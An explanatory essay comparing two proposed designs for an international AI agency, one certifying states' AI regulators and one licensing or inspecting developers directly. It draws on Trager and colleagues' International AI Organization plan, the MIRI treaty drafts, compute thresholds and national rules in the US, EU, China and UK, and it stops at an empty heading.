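# Certifying states or certifying AI developers: two designs for an international AI agency

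## Whom an international AI agency would examine

An international AI agency is a proposed body that would set safety standards for the most capable AI models and check compliance with them. None exists yet. Companies, academics and governments have proposed several versions, which differ on whether the agency should examine governments or the companies that build the models.

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The phrase "verify compliance" does not specify whose compliance. The US, the UK and China, which *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) had placed at the forefront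 of the field, did not sign.

A day after the statement came out, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for international safeguards on the technology their companies build. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control did not justify constraining AI with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council...*). The UK plans to use its coming G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards.

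### Frontier developers

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using very large amounts of data. Lawmakers often use training compute, the amount of arithmetic this takes, as a stand-in for how capable the model will be. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

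Few organisations cross that line because doing so takes so much hardware. Nvidia's H100, a common chip in AI data centres, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Ten thousand of them running at that rate would need nearly four months to reach 10²⁶ operations, and real training runs are less efficient. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, put the price of eight H100s at $200,000 to $300,000, so ten thousand would cost $250 million to $375 million, excluding buildings, electricity and staff.

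Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that pace holds, two years from now a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations by using only 10²⁵, and stay under the threshold. According to the National Law Review, California's Department of Technology must therefore review the definitions every year and may recommend changes.

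Private companies have paid for most AI development. Trager and colleagues report that in 2022 US companies invested about $47 billion in AI, the US government invested about $3 billion, and industry produced the overwhelming majority of leading models. Those figures are old, but Scher wrote in 2025 that large companies do most of the work on AI, whereas governments own the world's nuclear weapons. An international AI agency would therefore have to reach private companies, either directly or through their governments.

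### Why national rules may leave gaps

A model takes far less computing power to run than to train. Once a developer has trained it, people in almost any country can use it over the internet, or download it if the developer publishes it. A thief can copy it exactly, because it is a digital file. Trager and colleagues give the example of a biological or chemical agent designed with AI in one place and released far away. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may be ineffective even within the states that adopt it, because they remain exposed to what developers do elsewhere. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), a campaign announced at the UN, goes further and says only an international agreement can ensure safe development.

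Governments also compete, and if they believe that lighter rules give their companies an advantage, each has a reason to regulate a little less than its neighbours. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that opponents of AI regulation were already citing national competitiveness. Domestic politics can also weaken the rules. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits of developers from 2030. Its drafters removed that requirement "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

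How far this race would go is uncertain, because companies also have reasons to support common rules. Trager and colleagues note that a developer under strict rules at home would like its foreign rivals to face the same ones, and that selling in many countries costs less when the rules match. They add that an accident anywhere could turn investors and the public against the whole industry, much as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl damaged nuclear power. They propose shared minimum standards for threats to public safety, and would let each state decide questions such as privacy, on which the EU, the US and China already differ. Kratsios opposes creating a new international structure to constrain AI, whichever standards states might share.

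### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty normally binds only the states that join it. Companies must follow the laws of the places where they operate. When states want a treaty to change what companies do, they usually write its rules into national law and have their own regulators and courts apply them.

Deep-sea mining is a useful test of this rule because an international body deals directly with companies in that field. The International Seabed Authority contracts with firms that want to explore for minerals on the ocean floor beyond any state's jurisdiction, but a private applicant still needs a state to sponsor it. Judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea explained why in an advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). The law of the sea convention "binds only States Parties" (quoted in NUS Centre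 for International Law, 2019), so sponsorship exists to make companies, which are subjects of domestic law, comply with it too. The Authority's regulations apply to the contractor, and the sponsoring state must also meet its own obligations.

Unlike the ocean floor in that case, data centres lie within states' territory. An AI agency's inspectors could enter one only if the state where it stands agreed to admit them and gave them the legal power to demand access. A state can consent in advance by joining a treaty, and a later refusal would then breach that treaty.

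Even a very intrusive plan would rely on governments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability, has drafted a treaty under which an agency would monitor AI chips and inspect suspected secret data centres. According to Scher, governments would still have to join the treaty, move their countries' chips into facilities the agency can monitor, and pass the domestic bans.

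More than one government is often involved. A developer's home state is where it has its legal seat or management. A host state is any other state where it trains models, uses computing power or sells its products.

### Licences, inspections, audits and certificates

Writers on AI governance tend to group several kinds of checking together. Ho and colleagues, for instance, put audits, evaluations, certificates and licences under the heading of monitoring compliance. These are different acts, and the dispute over the agency is partly about who should perform each one.

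A licence is permission that someone must hold before acting. An airline needs an operating licence from its national aviation authority before carrying passengers. Under a licensing system, a frontier developer would need a licence before training or releasing a model.

An inspection is a direct check, usually on the spot, as when an engineer tests the brakes of a lift. Hans Blix also compared inspections to lift checks when he led the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. Trager and colleagues quote his remark that a sign saying the owner of the house had inspected the lift might not have the same credibility. For AI, inspectors might visit a data centre, read a developer's records or test a model.

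An audit compares records, procedures or results with a standard. Auditors can examine public authorities as well as companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits each country's system for overseeing aviation. Its auditors check whether the country has suitable laws, licenses its operators properly and resolves safety problems, but they do not test the aircraft themselves.

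Certification is a formal statement that a product, company or state meets a standard. The Forest Stewardship Council's label on timber is a familiar example. A sawmill can sell wood without the label, though perhaps for less money, whereas an airline cannot legally fly without a licence. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) describe two ways certification schemes can fail. Certificate holders may do little of what the certificate says they do, or the scheme may not achieve its own goals. The paper also distinguishes certificates that organisations award themselves from those that an outside party grants.

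To accredit is to approve the organisations that certify others. More than forty organisations certify against the Forest Stewardship Council's standards, and a single body, Assurance Services International, accredits them all. An agency that examined national regulators would similarly check the people who check AI developers. Proponents nevertheless call this certification, because the agency would also be vouching for the state's laws.

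### The two designs

Under jurisdictional certification, the agency decides whether a state's AI laws and their enforcement meet an international standard. The national regulator, which may belong to a state or to a bloc such as the EU, supervises the AI developers. Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would work this way.

Under direct oversight, the agency itself registers, inspects or licenses developers or their data centres. States agree to this by treaty and require companies on their territory to cooperate. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders called for an arrangement of this kind, with an international authority that could inspect systems and require audits (Fortune, 2023).

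Trager and colleagues call the choice between monitoring jurisdictions and monitoring firms a "key distinction". Debate about it often merges three questions: whom the rules legally bind, whom the agency examines, and who imposes the penalty. In aviation, one body conducts the audit and another can impose the penalty. ICAO's members are states, and ICAO audits states. If the US Federal Aviation Administration then finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the US, even though ICAO's auditors never examined those airlines.

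The IAEA, by contrast, inspects individual nuclear facilities under safeguards agreements with countries. If its inspectors detect a violation, the IAEA can refer it to the UN Security Council, whose members decide what to do. So an agency can examine individual sites closely and still leave punishment to governments.

For AI, the two designs would divide the work roughly as follows.

| Question | Jurisdictional certification | Direct oversight |
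|---|---|---|
| Whom do the rules legally bind? | Participating states; national law binds developers | Participating states; national law obliges developers to hold a licence or admit inspectors |
| Whom does the agency examine? | The state: its AI laws, its national regulator and its record of enforcement | The developer: its sites, records, hardware or models |
| Who imposes the penalty? | The national regulator, on a developer; other states, through trade limits, on a state that falls short | The agency, if states let it refuse or withdraw licences; otherwise national authorities, on a developer, and other states, on a state that breaks the treaty |

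The answers can also vary within a design. Trager and colleagues would allow a state that lacks a capable regulator to ask the agency to monitor its developers, but the state would keep the power to punish them. They also think certification could begin without a treaty that grants the agency special powers. States would then follow the standard because their access to other countries' markets depended on it.

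## How an agency would certify states

Trager and colleagues set out their plan for jurisdictional certification in August 2023. Their International AI Organization would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". It would cover only civilian AI, not systems that armed forces and intelligence services build for themselves. Trager and colleagues did not want civilian rules to wait for arms-control talks, which are slow and often fail.

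States with advanced AI industries would first set up their own regulators. Those regulators would help other countries build similar ones, exchange technical staff with them and decide what information was safe to share. The international agency would be set up after that, because it would certify national systems of regulation, which must already exist.

### From a standard to a certificate

The agency would draft a minimum standard with national regulators, companies and academics. The standard would set requirements for data centres, AI companies and the authorities that supervise them. For example, it might require testing whether a model will explain how to carry out a terrorist attack.

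Each participating state would then write the standard into its own law and could choose which institutions apply it. One country might create a single AI regulator, while another might divide the work among existing ministries. Trager and colleagues lean towards a single regulator, partly because a legislature would otherwise have to write separate rules for each use of AI.

Next, the agency would audit the state. It would check whether the legislature has adopted the standard and whether the state can reliably enforce it. The paper suggests judging enforcement by results, as the Financial Action Task Force does when it rates countries against eleven outcomes on money laundering and terrorist financing. For AI, one outcome might be that no data centre in the country sells computing time to an unlicensed developer.

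To certify a state, auditors would need to see its regulator's case files and talk to the regulator's technical staff, because reading statutes would not be enough. They would also want information from sources other than the government under audit. Trager and colleagues suggest that the agency could track where AI chips are and who owns them. If a state reported two large data centres and the agency's records showed enough chips for five, the auditors could ask where the remaining chips were.

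The agency would then grant or refuse the certificate. To keep it, a state would have to continue complying with the standard. The standard would change with the technology, so the state might have to amend its laws every few years. Any penalty would come from other states' trade laws.

A refusal could therefore cost a country a good deal of business, so states will care who runs the agency. The authors consider a UN body, an independent non-profit organisation and a public-private partnership, without settling on one. They suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries at the time, while still giving other states a say. They concede that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council agree less about AI than about aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons. Even so, they wanted governments to settle the agency's structure within six months of a global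 summit. They point out that 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the 1944 convention that created ICAO.

### The three licences

The agency could accept several kinds of national law, but Trager and colleagues describe one in detail. It would require each state to license large models, the companies that train them and the data centres used for training.

A developer would need the model licence before training anything above a compute threshold (10²⁴ operations in the proposal's example). The developer would tell the regulator how it planned to train the model, on what data and on which hardware. Either the developer or an outside party would assess the risks. The regulator would need the technical means to check that the training run took place on the declared hardware. After training, the regulator could also require protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers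 that make up the trained system) and against forbidden kinds of fine-tuning (further training that changes how a model behaves).

The company licence would depend on the developer's security, how it shares models and its record of compliance. A regulator could use the licence to stop a developer with a bad history even if the plans for its next project looked sound.

Data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialised AI chips, would need the third licence. An operator would have to account for every such chip it bought, keep its systems secure and report customers who trained frontier models or used them for high-risk purposes. It could not sell computing power to an unlicensed developer or for an unlicensed project, so a developer that tried to avoid the first two licences would have to find an operator willing to risk losing the third.

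The example thresholds for models and data centres are fairly consistent, because the smallest data centre that needed a licence could train the smallest model that needed one in about a month. This assumes 1,000 chips running at 40% of the peak speed of an H100. At full peak speed, they would perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁴ in a little under twelve days. At the prices Scher gives, the chips would cost roughly $25 million to $38 million.

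The authors note two weaknesses in a simple chip count. First, newer chips do more work, so total computing speed may be a better measure. Second, a developer could spread one training run over several sites, each below the limit. Regulators would then have to consider how close the sites are to one another and how fast the connections between them are, and compare different operators' reports about the same customer.

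As of late 2026, 10²⁴ operations is far below the frontier. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier developers a hundred times higher, at 10²⁶. Ten thousand H100s running at peak speed would pass 10²⁴ in about 28 hours.

The threshold has also become too high in one respect, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. At the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues cite, a developer could now use about 2 × 10²² operations to match a model trained with 10²⁴ in August 2023. A state that had kept the original figure would be licensing many models well behind the leaders while missing others as capable as the ones its lawmakers had in mind. Trager and colleagues expected the figure to need adjusting as algorithms improved, so the agency would have to update it and check that every certified state has adopted the change.

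The authors would add legal liability to the licences. They observe that in the US, someone harmed by an AI system may struggle even to establish standing, the right to bring a case. They want new laws that penalise developers who breach the standards for developing and releasing models.

### Trade follows the certificate

Conditional market access is meant to enforce certification. Participating states would import an AI product only if its entire supply chain ran through certified states. Trager and colleagues would also apply this rule to goods whose development involved AI, so it could cover a water pump designed with a model trained in an uncertified country.

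A customs officer cannot tell which AI model helped to design a pump by looking at it. The timber trade handles a similar problem with chain-of-custody audits, in which every business that handles the wood keeps certified records. The authors think comparable methods could work for digital goods, and mention techniques for marking a file's owner and showing whether anyone has altered it. They admit that software is harder to control than physical products. A broad import rule would probably depend on manufacturers' own declarations, with spot checks and penalties for false statements.

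Exports look easier to police. Participating states could refuse to send AI chips, models and other AI products to uncertified states. Chips are physical objects, and only a few companies in a few countries can make advanced ones, so a small number of governments could block most of the supply. A certified state might still not get chips, because governments also restrict chip exports for other reasons, including rivalry with the buyer. Under the proposal, exporting states would coordinate as they already do on missile technology and chemical-weapons ingredients. Members of those arrangements tell one another about sensitive sales and agree not to undercut a member that has turned a buyer away.

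Trade restrictions of this kind could be challenged under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which limit discrimination between trading partners. Trager and colleagues think the restrictions would probably survive. The WTO agreements on goods and services permit measures necessary to protect life or health, as long as they are not arbitrary or a cover for protectionism, and contain a separate exception for essential security interests. The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade also favours rules that follow international standards, and the agency would supply those standards.

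A WTO panel would still ask whether the restrictions were necessary, weighing the importance of their aim, how much they contribute to it, how much they restrict trade and whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. The authors are confident about the importance of the aim, but say that contribution and alternatives depend on how states draft the controls. The import rule for ordinary goods seems the most open to challenge. Two pumps can be identical even if only one maker used an AI model from a certified state, and the authors say only that the exceptions "can arguably" cover how a product is made. Lawyers also dispute whether existing trade law covers AI.

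### Making enforcement a condition

In the basic version of the plan, each certified state decides for itself whether to adopt these trade rules, which leaves a free-rider problem. Cutting off a trading partner hurts the state that does it, while every other state benefits from a safer industry, so each government would prefer that another impose the penalty. Free-riding is a common reason states do not enforce the agreements they sign.

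The stronger version makes the trade rules part of the standard, so a state could earn a certificate only if its own law restricted AI trade with uncertified states. A government that quietly kept buying from an uncertified state would risk losing its own certificate, and with it access to every other member's market. Enforcement would then happen by default. Governments that wanted to spare an offender would have to act together to change the international rules, which takes time and political effort. Trager and colleagues write that "avoiding enforcement rather than enforcement" becomes the collective-action problem.

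The paper acknowledges that the reversal is only partial. Someone at the agency must still refuse or withdraw a certificate before any of this happens, and member governments can try to influence that decision. A stronger agreement is also harder to launch, because legislatures must commit to restrictions before they know the targets. Under the proposal, states would have some lead time before the condition took effect.

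They also warn that the departure of one key state could set off a cascade. Suppose five certified states trade AI products with one another. One accounts for 40% of the market and the other four for 15% each. If one of the smaller states gives up its certificate while the other four states keep theirs, it loses all its foreign customers.

Then the large state leaves, and the remaining four must stop trading with it. A small state that stays can sell to the other three, which make up 45% of the original market. If it also leaves, it can sell only to the large state, which makes up 40%, so staying is still slightly better. But if one small state leaves, each of the remaining three can sell to 30% of the market by staying or 55% by leaving, so all three have a commercial reason to leave.

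Real governments would also weigh the safety benefits and the cost of complying. Trager and colleagues expect that after such an exit the agreement might revert to the voluntary version or not survive. They still think the mandatory rule is worth considering, and say it has worked well in parts of shipping regulation. Because the rule obliges everyone else to cut trade, it is effective against a small state but fragile when a large one leaves.

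### A state that fails and then passes

An imaginary country of 20 million people has one sizeable AI developer and four data centres above the 1,000-chip line. Its software companies sell mostly abroad, so the government wants a certificate. Parliament copies the agency's standard into law and sets up a regulator with 15 staff, nearly all of them lawyers.

The legal part of the audit goes well. The auditors then ask for the regulator's files and find that a data-centre operator had reported a customer's training run, as the law required. The run was big enough to need a licence, which the customer did not have. The regulator sent one letter, received no reply, and had nobody on staff who could read the data centre's usage logs well enough to establish what the customer had trained, so the agency refuses the certificate.

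Certified states stop buying the country's AI products, and chip exporters hold back the next delivery to its data centres. The developer and the data-centre operators, who might once have lobbied against a well-funded regulator, now need one. The government hires eight engineers, gives the regulator power to cut off unlicensed customers and asks the agency for help. The agency sends specialists seconded from other members. The regulator reopens the old case, works out the size of the training run, fines the customer and makes it apply for a licence. A year later the auditors return, take a new sample of files, find that the regulator has followed up every report, and certify the state.

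After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan's aviation system in 2016 and raised a significant safety concern, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the US trained Kyrgyz officials on site. France, the UK and Singapore hosted donated courses. The concern was resolved, and Trager and colleagues cite the episode as a model for the AI agency.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, suggests that states are more likely to fail certification because they lack capacity than because they lack laws. The Beijing-based organisation assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. More than half had fairly stable laws, policies and ethical rules on AI. Fewer than 40% had comparable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits, and only about a fifth had them for limiting what an AI system may do once in use. The conference's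 own indicators are broader than the licensing standard that Trager and colleagues describe, and they count ethical guidelines together with binding law. Even so, many of these countries appear to have written rules faster than they have trained people to apply them.

### What the leading states had built by December 2026

The plan depends on a forecast by Trager and colleagues. They presumed that regulators in the leading AI states had begun to take up the task, and thought it likely that national systems combining liability with licensing, "or a close substitute", would emerge in the coming years. That was reasonable in 2023. A month after their paper came out, the office of US Senator Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a proposal for an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. Its conditions included testing before deployment and incident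 reporting, but Congress never enacted the proposal.

As of December 2026, no US federal statute requires frontier developers to hold a licence, but the government has influenced when companies release their models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 stated that it did not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. OpenAI then first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited for approval before launching it widely.

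*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, describes these steps together as licensing in all but name. It objects that Congress never authorised the system, that the government has not published the framework behind it, and that a president could use it to favour friendly companies. The secrecy would also hinder a certifying agency, whose auditors are supposed to compare a state's law with a standard. In the US they would find decisions about individual models and a framework they could not read. The US has shown that it can hold back a model but lacks the law, which is the reverse of the imaginary country's problem above.

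The published US commitments are voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan with the White House that includes independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, which describes the result as continued self-regulation. In early December the companies and the White House set deadlines. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. A Semafor report carried in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord nonbinding. A company that missed a deadline would be embarrassed, but a court could not punish it for breaking the accord.

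Congress may yet supply a law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

| Bill | Who tests the models | How close it comes to licensing |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
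| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

MONITOR is closest to the model licence, although its approval applies at release and Trager and colleagues would have the regulator step in before training. SAFE goes further in other respects, since it would let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which means mid-2028 even if Congress passed it at once. Under the July version of FRONTIER, which its sponsor has since revised, the government would license the outside verifiers and developers would only have to register, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). As Hashim and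 colleagues describe them, all three bills apply to models and their developers, and none relies on licensing data centres.

None of the three is close to becoming law. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that lawmakers had reached no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse.

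The EU has the most complete legislation of the four. Its AI Act of 2024 has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act specifies what they must document and, for the most powerful models, which risks they must assess. It also gives the European Commission power to fine a developer or have a model withdrawn. As passed, the Act does not require developers to get permission before training, but these duties and powers are a plausible substitute for the model licence. The Act has no equivalent of the licence for data centres.

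China has separate rules for generative AI services, the labelling of AI-made content, human-like chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), according to the World Internet Conference. The 2023 rules on generative services require public services that could sway opinion to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. For a chatbot aimed at the Chinese public, this comes close to a release licence. But the requirement depends on what the service does, so a developer can train a very large model for internal use without triggering it.

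The UK's AI Security Institute had evaluated more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025. The government created it in 2023 to test and study models, but gave it no power to license them. Parliament would have to create a regulator to do that, which would have plenty of existing expertise to draw on.

If an agency opened now and required all three licences, it would have to turn away the US, the EU, China and the UK. Its certificate would then give access to none of the largest AI markets, so other states would have little reason to earn one. The agency could start with a lower standard, such as an enforceable duty to assess and report risks and a regulator that can take a model off the market. The EU could probably meet that standard today. The US could come close by passing SAFE or MONITOR and giving the new regulator enough staff.

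## How an agency would license or inspect developers directly

An agency with direct oversight would do part of the national regulators' work itself. Its staff would deal with the developer even if the developer's government had no AI regulator good enough to certify.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that accountability must extend to the makers of AI, as it does in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wants a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). His remarks would fit either design, since airlines are accountable for safety even though ICAO audits only states.

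### Four powers

A city health department can register restaurants, inspect their kitchens, issue the permits they need to open and order them to close. An international agency could have the same four powers over AI developers and data centres, and each would require more from national governments than the one before.

Under registration, developers, or governments on their behalf, tell the agency what hardware they have and perhaps which training runs they plan. The agency cannot refuse anything at this stage. It still needs national laws that make the declarations compulsory, because otherwise only cooperative companies will file.

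Inspection lets the agency check those declarations. The government has to admit the inspectors and give them a legal right to read records and test models.

An agency that licenses developers can refuse them permission to train or release a model. National law must then make it an offence to do either without permission, and national courts must accept an international body's refusal as valid.

A stop order interrupts work that has already begun, when the developer may have spent tens of millions of dollars. Unless the agency can switch off the chips itself, the national regulator or the police will have to carry out the order.

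### OpenAI's 2023 proposal

In the short OpenAI post *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would oversee efforts to build such AI once they passed a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed their models and how they secured them.

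These powers amount to inspection and part of licensing. The authority could limit a release, but the post does not mention a power to approve training runs or halt them. The closest the post comes to a stop order is a separate suggestion that developers agree to cap the yearly growth in AI capability, with a new organisation backing the agreement.

Altman and his co-founders also wanted the authority to focus on risks to human existence and leave countries to decide questions such as what an AI may say. Models below a "significant capability threshold" would be exempt from licences and audits.

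The authority could apparently decide for itself which systems to inspect and what restrictions to impose. It would still need governments to give it access and to punish anyone who ignored it, but the post does not explain how it would get them to do either. The post discusses governments mainly as an intermediate step. Companies could first adopt parts of the future rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them.

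### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published a much fuller text in two versions, which differ greatly in who would be in charge. The earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would create an agency with a conference of all member states, a technical secretariat and a 15-member executive council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat on the executive council, and the conference would elect the other ten members from different regions.

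*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) replaced this arrangement with a coalition led by the US and China, which would be the only initial members of its Executive Council. The council could act only if both countries agreed, and either country could veto a decision by the Coalition Technical Body, which would employ the specialists and do the daily work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a conference version under the same title in July 2026.

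Both versions aim to halt progress towards superintelligence, so their licensing rules cover only the training that would remain legal. States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but not for smaller ones. Further training of existing models would have a lower ceiling of 10²³ operations.

The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above its threshold in mid-2025. An agency that licensed frontier models instead of forbidding them would need different rules for the largest training runs.

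The treaty also requires a register of chips, because compute limits are of little use if nobody knows where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member state would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, make sure it was in a declared facility, and send the technical body a list of locations and serial numbers. States would update the list every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The threshold is so low that the register would probably include many universities and small firms as well as the large companies.

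The technical body would inspect the declared facilities continuously. It could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements, or rerun a sample of the work an operator had declared. If these methods could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

Inspectors could also visit suspected secret sites. The host government would have 24 hours to let them in, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year. In the earlier draft, a majority of the 15 council members could order a visit. In the later draft, the council acts by consensus, so the US or China could block a visit to a secret data centre on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which Scher and colleagues expect to keep working in parallel.

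Once a state had joined, the technical body could refuse a transfer of chips or order a pause in a training run without asking the state's government again. In an emergency, the body's director could also tighten the compute thresholds for 30 days, but keeping them tighter would require the council's approval. The body would still need the government to write the ban into national law, search private buildings, move chips and punish offenders.

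The technical body could require hardware that lets the Executive Council disable chips remotely when it cannot verify compliance, so that enforcing a stop order would no longer depend on the local police. When Scher and colleagues wrote, no chips were adequately protected against tampering by a capable state. They thought the most relevant estimate was that developing such chips would take two to five more years.

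They also concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. They suggest starting with weaker measures. The US and China would first declare some of their hardware, then notify each other of large training runs, and later test ways to verify how chips are used. Binding limits would come after that.

### Other proposals for direct licensing

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants an international agency whose tests would determine whether a developer could continue to train or deploy a model, which amounts to a licence. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a UN treaty and an organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research. Under their proposal, developers would have to prove that a model was safe. Ideally a developer would explain how its system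 reaches conclusions, but they acknowledge that nobody can yet do this.

Tolga Bilge's treaty would create an international commission and reserve the larger training runs for a joint laboratory. Each of these agencies would need governments to join its treaty and to make developers cooperate.

Under the proposals, regulation would start at very different levels of training compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, running efficiently, would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations. At that speed, the same small cluster would reach the other thresholds in the times below.

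| Proposal | Rules begin at | Time on 16 H100s | Further limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ operations | 18 hours | In a related paper, only an international laboratory may go above 10²⁴ |
| MIRI | 10²² | 7 days | Ban above 10²⁴ |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 10 weeks | Only the joint laboratory may go above 10²³, and nobody above 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | 20 years | None by compute |

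An agency that used the lowest threshold could receive applications from anyone able to run half a million dollars' worth of chips for a weekend. PauseAI's agency would examine far fewer developers, though it would also consider a model's size and expected capabilities.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would rely on a network of AI safety institutes like the UK's. The institutes could set the compute threshold, choose when to examine a model during training, and decide whether its risks were acceptable, without asking a government's permission each time. According to the paper's abstract, they could also pause development. Under the detailed provisions, however, member states must enforce the pause, so the power to stop a training run would stay with governments.

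The proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is an extreme form of direct oversight. A single international laboratory would train every model above the threshold, leaving no outside frontier developers to license. Inspectors would still need to check that everyone else stayed below the threshold. The laboratory could choose its own projects, but it would need governments to supply money and chips and to ban its competitors. It would also judge its own work, whereas Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory from their treaty's audits.

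### A training run under the MIRI treaty

Suppose Canada has joined the later version of the MIRI treaty and a company in Montreal wants to train a general-purpose model. The run will use 5 × 10²³ operations, half the legal maximum. On 500 H100s at 40% of peak speed, it would take about a month.

Canada has to report the run to the agency before it starts and provide all the training code and data, with an estimate of the total operations. The company cannot apply to the agency itself, so it files first with an office in Ottawa. The treaty has no rules for this national step. It sets no deadline for the Canadian government and provides no remedy if the government delays.

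The technical body's staff then examine the code and data, either at the data centre or over a secure connection. A log records which data they open. They can ask for any other document and can refuse the run if they don't get enough access. The code may use only training methods on an approved list.

The treaty does not define how safe the finished model must be, so the company cannot insist on approval by meeting a known standard. OpenAI's post mentions safety standards without describing any. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would let examiners ask for a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks stay below a set level, but would leave the institutes to decide that level.

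An American and a Chinese inspector visit the data centre. They check the code against the approved list but may not take away any data or storage devices. Training cannot begin until both have approved it in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. The treaty does not set a time limit, require reasons for a refusal, or provide for an inspector who fails to turn up. Under the earlier draft, 30 days without a reply would have counted as approval, but the agency could have extended the period as often as it liked.

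In this case the Chinese inspector approves the run and the American refuses. If both had approved it, the technical body could still have asked for copies of the partly trained model and paused the run over "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", which the treaty does not define.

The company has no right of appeal. The earlier draft would have let Canada appeal to the agency's director or the council over an excessive delay, but that provision does not mention refusals. Under the later version, Canada could use the general procedure for disputes between states and expect a clarification from the US within five days. If that did not settle the matter, Canada could go to the Executive Council, where the US could veto a complaint about its own inspector.

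If the company loses patience and starts training without approval, inspectors should notice quickly because the data centre is under continuous monitoring. Canada must then halt the run and report it, and only the technical body can let it resume. The treaty also sets no fine or other penalty for an unapproved training run, although it calls for proportionate penalties for forbidden research.

If Canada refuses to act, the treaty's council can require closer monitoring, make Canada give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The treaty defines unauthorised development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Other members may respond to such an attempt with sabotage or military force as a last resort, so a dispute over one month of computing in Montreal could, at least on paper, become a security crisis.

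### The case for direct oversight

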